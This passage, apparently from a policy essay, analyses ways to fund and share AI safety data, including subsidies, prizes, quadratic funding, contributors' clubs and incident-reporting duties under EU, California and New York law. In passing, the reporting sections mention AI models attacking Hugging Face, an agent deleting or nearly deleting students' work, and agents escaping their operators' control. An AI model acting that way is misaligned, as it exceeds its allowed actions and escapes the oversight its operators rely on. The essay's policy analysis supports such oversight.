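In the last row, the large developer would have bought nearly enough cases without a subsidy. With an 80 per cent subsidy, it buys 11 million, most of them worth far less than they cost. Too large a subsidy is usually a worse mistake than too small a one, so a funder who is unsure should start low. A 50 per cent subsidy would raise the net gain to $400 million with five equal developers and be exactly right with two. But with one dominant developer, even 50 per cent is too much and cuts the net gain from $609 million to $336 million.

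Who receives the money also matters. In Tsoy's model, for instance, a small subsidy to the company that supplies a chatbot may mostly save that company's clients money.

The funder also needs to know what the cases really cost. If a developer buys them from its own subsidiary and reports a price of $1.25 million per thousand instead of $1 million, an 80 per cent subsidy covers the entire true cost, so the developer has no reason to stop at 625 thousand.

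### Paying for quantity when quality is hidden

A developer that pays $200 of a test case's $1,000 cost has some reason to insist on good cases. This safeguard disappears if the funder instead pays a flat $800 for every case anyone submits. A language model can write an unchecked case for about a cent, so a supplier would make nearly $800 on each and gain nothing by having a person check them.

Inspecting a sample can prevent the crudest abuse. The funder might pay a reviewer $30 per case to check 100 random cases from a batch of 10,000, and refuse the whole batch if more than five of the 100 are bad. A batch in which 10 per cent of the cases are bad would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. The check costs $3,000 and protects a payment of $8 million.

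Sampling doesn't work as well for checking originality. A supplier could submit 10,000 versions of one jailbreak, and every item in the sample would work. The funder could pay less for similar items, although suppliers can exploit the payment rules discussed earlier by using false names, and those rules can penalise honest sellers. Or the funder could let someone who needs the data judge the submissions. A developer, unlike an official with a checklist, can tell whether an attack defeats its current filter.

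Alternatives to a simple subsidy differ mainly in what triggers the payment or other benefit, who judges the result, and which obstacle they remove.

| Instrument | What triggers the benefit | Who judges quality | Main obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A promising proposal | Reviewers, mostly in advance | First-copy cost and the risk of failure |
| Prize | A result that meets a published standard | A test or a jury | The funder's ignorance of who can do the work |
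| Commissioned dataset | Delivery of what the contract specifies | The funder, by inspection | A gap that nobody has reason to fill |
| Matching fund | Contributions from others | Those contributors | Part of the incentive to free-ride |
| Contributors' club | A member's own contribution | The other members | Free-riding |
| Reporting duty | An event that the law defines, with a penalty for silence | A regulator | Withholding |
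| Legal protection | Sharing in an approved way | Usually nobody | Fear of lawsuits and penalties |

### Grants, prizes and commissions

In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, Hitch described two ways of buying aircraft. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps announced roughly what kind of aircraft it wanted. Companies built one to three prototypes at their own expense, and the Air Corps flew them at Dayton. The winner got a production contract and the losers got nothing. By 1962, developing a new aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so companies competed with drawings instead, and the government usually paid even for those. The companies tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic. Once the Air Force had chosen a winner, competition ended, and it had to supervise the work closely.

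A research grant is like the later system, because reviewers judge a proposal for a dataset that does not exist yet. But most safety datasets are cheap enough to prototype. A funder that wants a test of medical advice could pay ten groups $10,000 each to write 200 items, then give the best group $200,000 to write the full test. The pilots would add $100,000 to the cost, but the funder could judge actual items instead of proposals. Arrow gave a similar reason for starting with many different studies, which is that nobody knows at first which approach is best, and researchers can drop the less promising ones as results come in.

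Prizes put the risk on the entrants. Suppose writing a full test costs $100,000 and the prize is $1 million. If the groups are equally able, about ten will enter, since with ten entrants each can expect only to break even. The funder gets the best of ten attempts, which is valuable if nobody knows how to write a good test. But the ten groups together spend $1 million, and the contest excludes anyone who cannot afford to lose $100,000. Prizes suit work in which each attempt is cheap and success is easy to verify, as with bug bounties for jailbreaks.

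A commission makes more sense when the funder already knows what is missing, such as test cases in Khmer, and several firms could do the work. The national data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed would work partly this way. Neither a prize nor a specification suits maintenance very well, because nobody knows in advance which answers will turn out to be wrong. Following Arrow's comparison with professional services, a funder could employ an editor for each major test to correct its answers and retire its leaked items, and renew the contract if users are satisfied.

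Published funding totals rarely separate shared data from other research. In November 2026, New York's governor launched an AI research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, with $55 million in backing, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and the American foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research. A modest share of such sums could pay for a lot of data. At $300 each, a tenth of the Binghamton centre's $55 million would buy about 18,000 test cases, 50% more than the 12,000 practice prompts that MLCommons publishes for each language.

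### Matching funds

A funder that adds $4 to every dollar the developers spend is in effect paying an 80 per cent subsidy. The funder still has to choose the rate, and each developer would still prefer another developer to provide the money being matched.

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, derives the match from the contributions themselves. If n contributors give c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

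(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the funder pays the difference between this and what they gave. In the five-developer example, $1 million buys a thousand cases, so each developer gains 10 times the sum of the square roots, in millions of dollars. Its own contribution of c therefore adds 10√c to its gain, whatever the others do. It does best to give $25 million. The project receives (5 × 5)² = $625 million, exactly the optimal amount, and the funder pays $500 million.

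The formula also gives the right total when one developer has 84 per cent of the benefit. That developer gives $441 million, each small one gives $1 million, and the funder adds only $180 million. The funder doesn't need to know in advance how much each developer gains, because it can infer this from their contributions. An 80 per cent subsidy would have led to far too much spending, because the large developer would have paid only 20 per cent of the cost while receiving 84 per cent of the benefit.

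Quadratic funding is even more vulnerable to false names than the payment rules for data pools. A single $10,000 donation gets no match. If a labelling firm splits the same $10,000 into $100 donations to its own project under 100 names, the project receives (100 × 10)² = $1 million. Contributors can get a similar result without false names by secretly reimbursing each other. The method therefore needs reliable identity checks and a limit on the total match. Identity checks are feasible for five developers but difficult for thousands of small donors.

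The results of a matching fund also depend on what its contributors value. A fund that matches developers' money would do little for victims of fraud unless somebody contributes on the victims' behalf.

### Clubs that admit only contributors

A club can solve the free-riding problem without outside money, because it can exclude developers that don't contribute. Suppose the five developers agree that each must add 125 thousand new test cases to a shared collection, and that only contributors can use it. A member gains $250 million from the 625 thousand cases and pays $125 million, so it nets $125 million. A developer that stays out makes 25 thousand cases for itself and nets $25 million. All five therefore have good reason to join, and the club reaches the optimum.

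Clubs also help when developers worry about helping their rivals. If each loses 10 cents for every dollar a rival gains, five developers that pool their data without a minimum contribution produce 9,000 cases in total. With an enforceable minimum, the best club for them would produce 225,000 cases and raise their joint net gain from $81 million to $225 million.

Equal contributions don't work if members benefit very unequally. A small developer that gets 4 per cent of the benefit would gain $50 million from the full collection, so it would refuse to make cases costing $125 million. The club could ask it for less, but would then have to decide how much less. Members may also fill their quotas with cheap cases and keep the best ones for themselves, so the club faces the same quality problem as a funder. But the club has the advantage that its members use the data and will notice if the cases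 are bad.

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the closest existing example of such a club, although it has not published any minimum contribution. The main drawback of a club is that it excludes people, such as university researchers, who could have used the data for free. Admitting them as non-paying members would do the developers little harm if the data are training examples, but for hidden test items and working jailbreaks, keeping membership small is partly the purpose. A public funder could also pay the contribution of a developer whose weak safeguards endanger the public.

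### Duties to report incidents

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some developers to report serious failures. New York defines "frontier" developers as those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
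| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Normal deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new state technology office |
| What others receive | No routine public report | Annual anonymised totals from 2027 | Annual anonymised totals from 2028 |

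Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the part of the act that contains the European duty. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to people's health. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

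The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI had already told the office about its models' attack on Hugging Face. In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where in the EU these had effects, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). These questions suggest that the original reports lacked some of the information the Commission wanted. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build its own capacity to verify what developers declare.

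The reporting duties cover only some failures. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model only if it kills or injures someone (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). An agent deleting students' work, or nearly deleting it, would not qualify on that ground.

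The wording of a deadline can affect whether companies look for failures. California's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer may prefer not to investigate a suspicious log. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes deliberate ignorance harder to defend. California had considered a 72-hour deadline in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but SB 53 left it out, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

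Penalties are small for the largest developers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods 2025). Suppose public knowledge of an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost customers, and the authorities have a 50% chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected penalty for not reporting is $500,000, so the company would report only if it could do so confidentially. New York and California both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and these exemptions may therefore lead to more reports.

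That confidentiality also limits the benefit. The Californian statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office can share its reports with other government bodies. Neither law gives other developers access to the reports. Developers might learn from an annual total that four agents escaped their operators' control, but they need to know how the escapes happened to prevent another. The aviation database is more useful because it contains the pilots' accounts, with names removed.

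New York could go further without new legislation. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law), the state's office may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including of information produced after an incident. It could ask for a short technical account that other developers may read, while keeping the company's name and customer records confidential. There are so few large developers that some readers would probably guess the name, but the account might still be worth publishing if it helps other developers fix the same fault.

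### Existing data and future data

Incident reports, like airline crash data, are suitable for compulsory sharing. A duty to report adds the cost of writing the report and may discourage record-keeping, but accidents happen without anyone choosing to produce data. Training sets and test cases are different because somebody has to choose to pay for them.

In the five-developer example, a one-off duty to share existing test cases brings a large gain, while a rule covering all future cases cuts production by four-fifths. In practice, developers do not know whether a one-off duty will be repeated. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the government will make it share next year's cases too. Production then falls from 125 thousand cases to about 65 thousand. If the government never issues the second order, the developers have about half as many private cases as before, and their joint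 net gain is $115 million instead of $125 million.

If a government forces developers to release their safety data without payment, a written promise never to do so again would help only if developers believed it, and a later government could break it. Paying for the data avoids this problem because developers then have no reason to fear the next request. If the government pays well, they may produce more. But the price has to depend on quality, or developers will fill their archives with worthless data in the hope of selling it.

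A permanent duty to share can also work when combined with a subsidy. With an 80 per cent subsidy, the developers make the optimal 625 thousand cases, and everyone can use them. Funders can create the same combination by contract if they pay only for data that the producer agrees to release, with a delay or restricted access for items that release would spoil. Such contracts do not cover data that companies produce entirely with their own money.

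### Legal protection for people who share

Legal protection is the right remedy when someone already has useful data and would share them but for the legal risk. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. New York's law creates no new right to sue, but Bot Mutiny points out that it does not address lawsuits under other laws. An exemption from public-records requests stops a journalist from obtaining a report from the state, but does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own documents.

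Protecting employees, who could otherwise lose their jobs for disclosing a failure, may be more effective than protecting companies. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires large developers to maintain an internal channel for employees to raise concerns. Employees' reports to the state, like the companies' own, are exempt from public-records requests, so other developers will not necessarily learn from them.

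Broader immunity could make companies more careless, because a developer that could escape all liability by reporting a fault would have less reason to prevent it. The law can avoid this by protecting the report but not the conduct. In the earlier example of a patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong doses, a court could exclude the report that the company later sent to a safety database but still admit the log showing that staff already knew about the fault. The patient would have the same evidence as if the company had never reported, and other developers would learn how to look for the same fault in their own chatbots.
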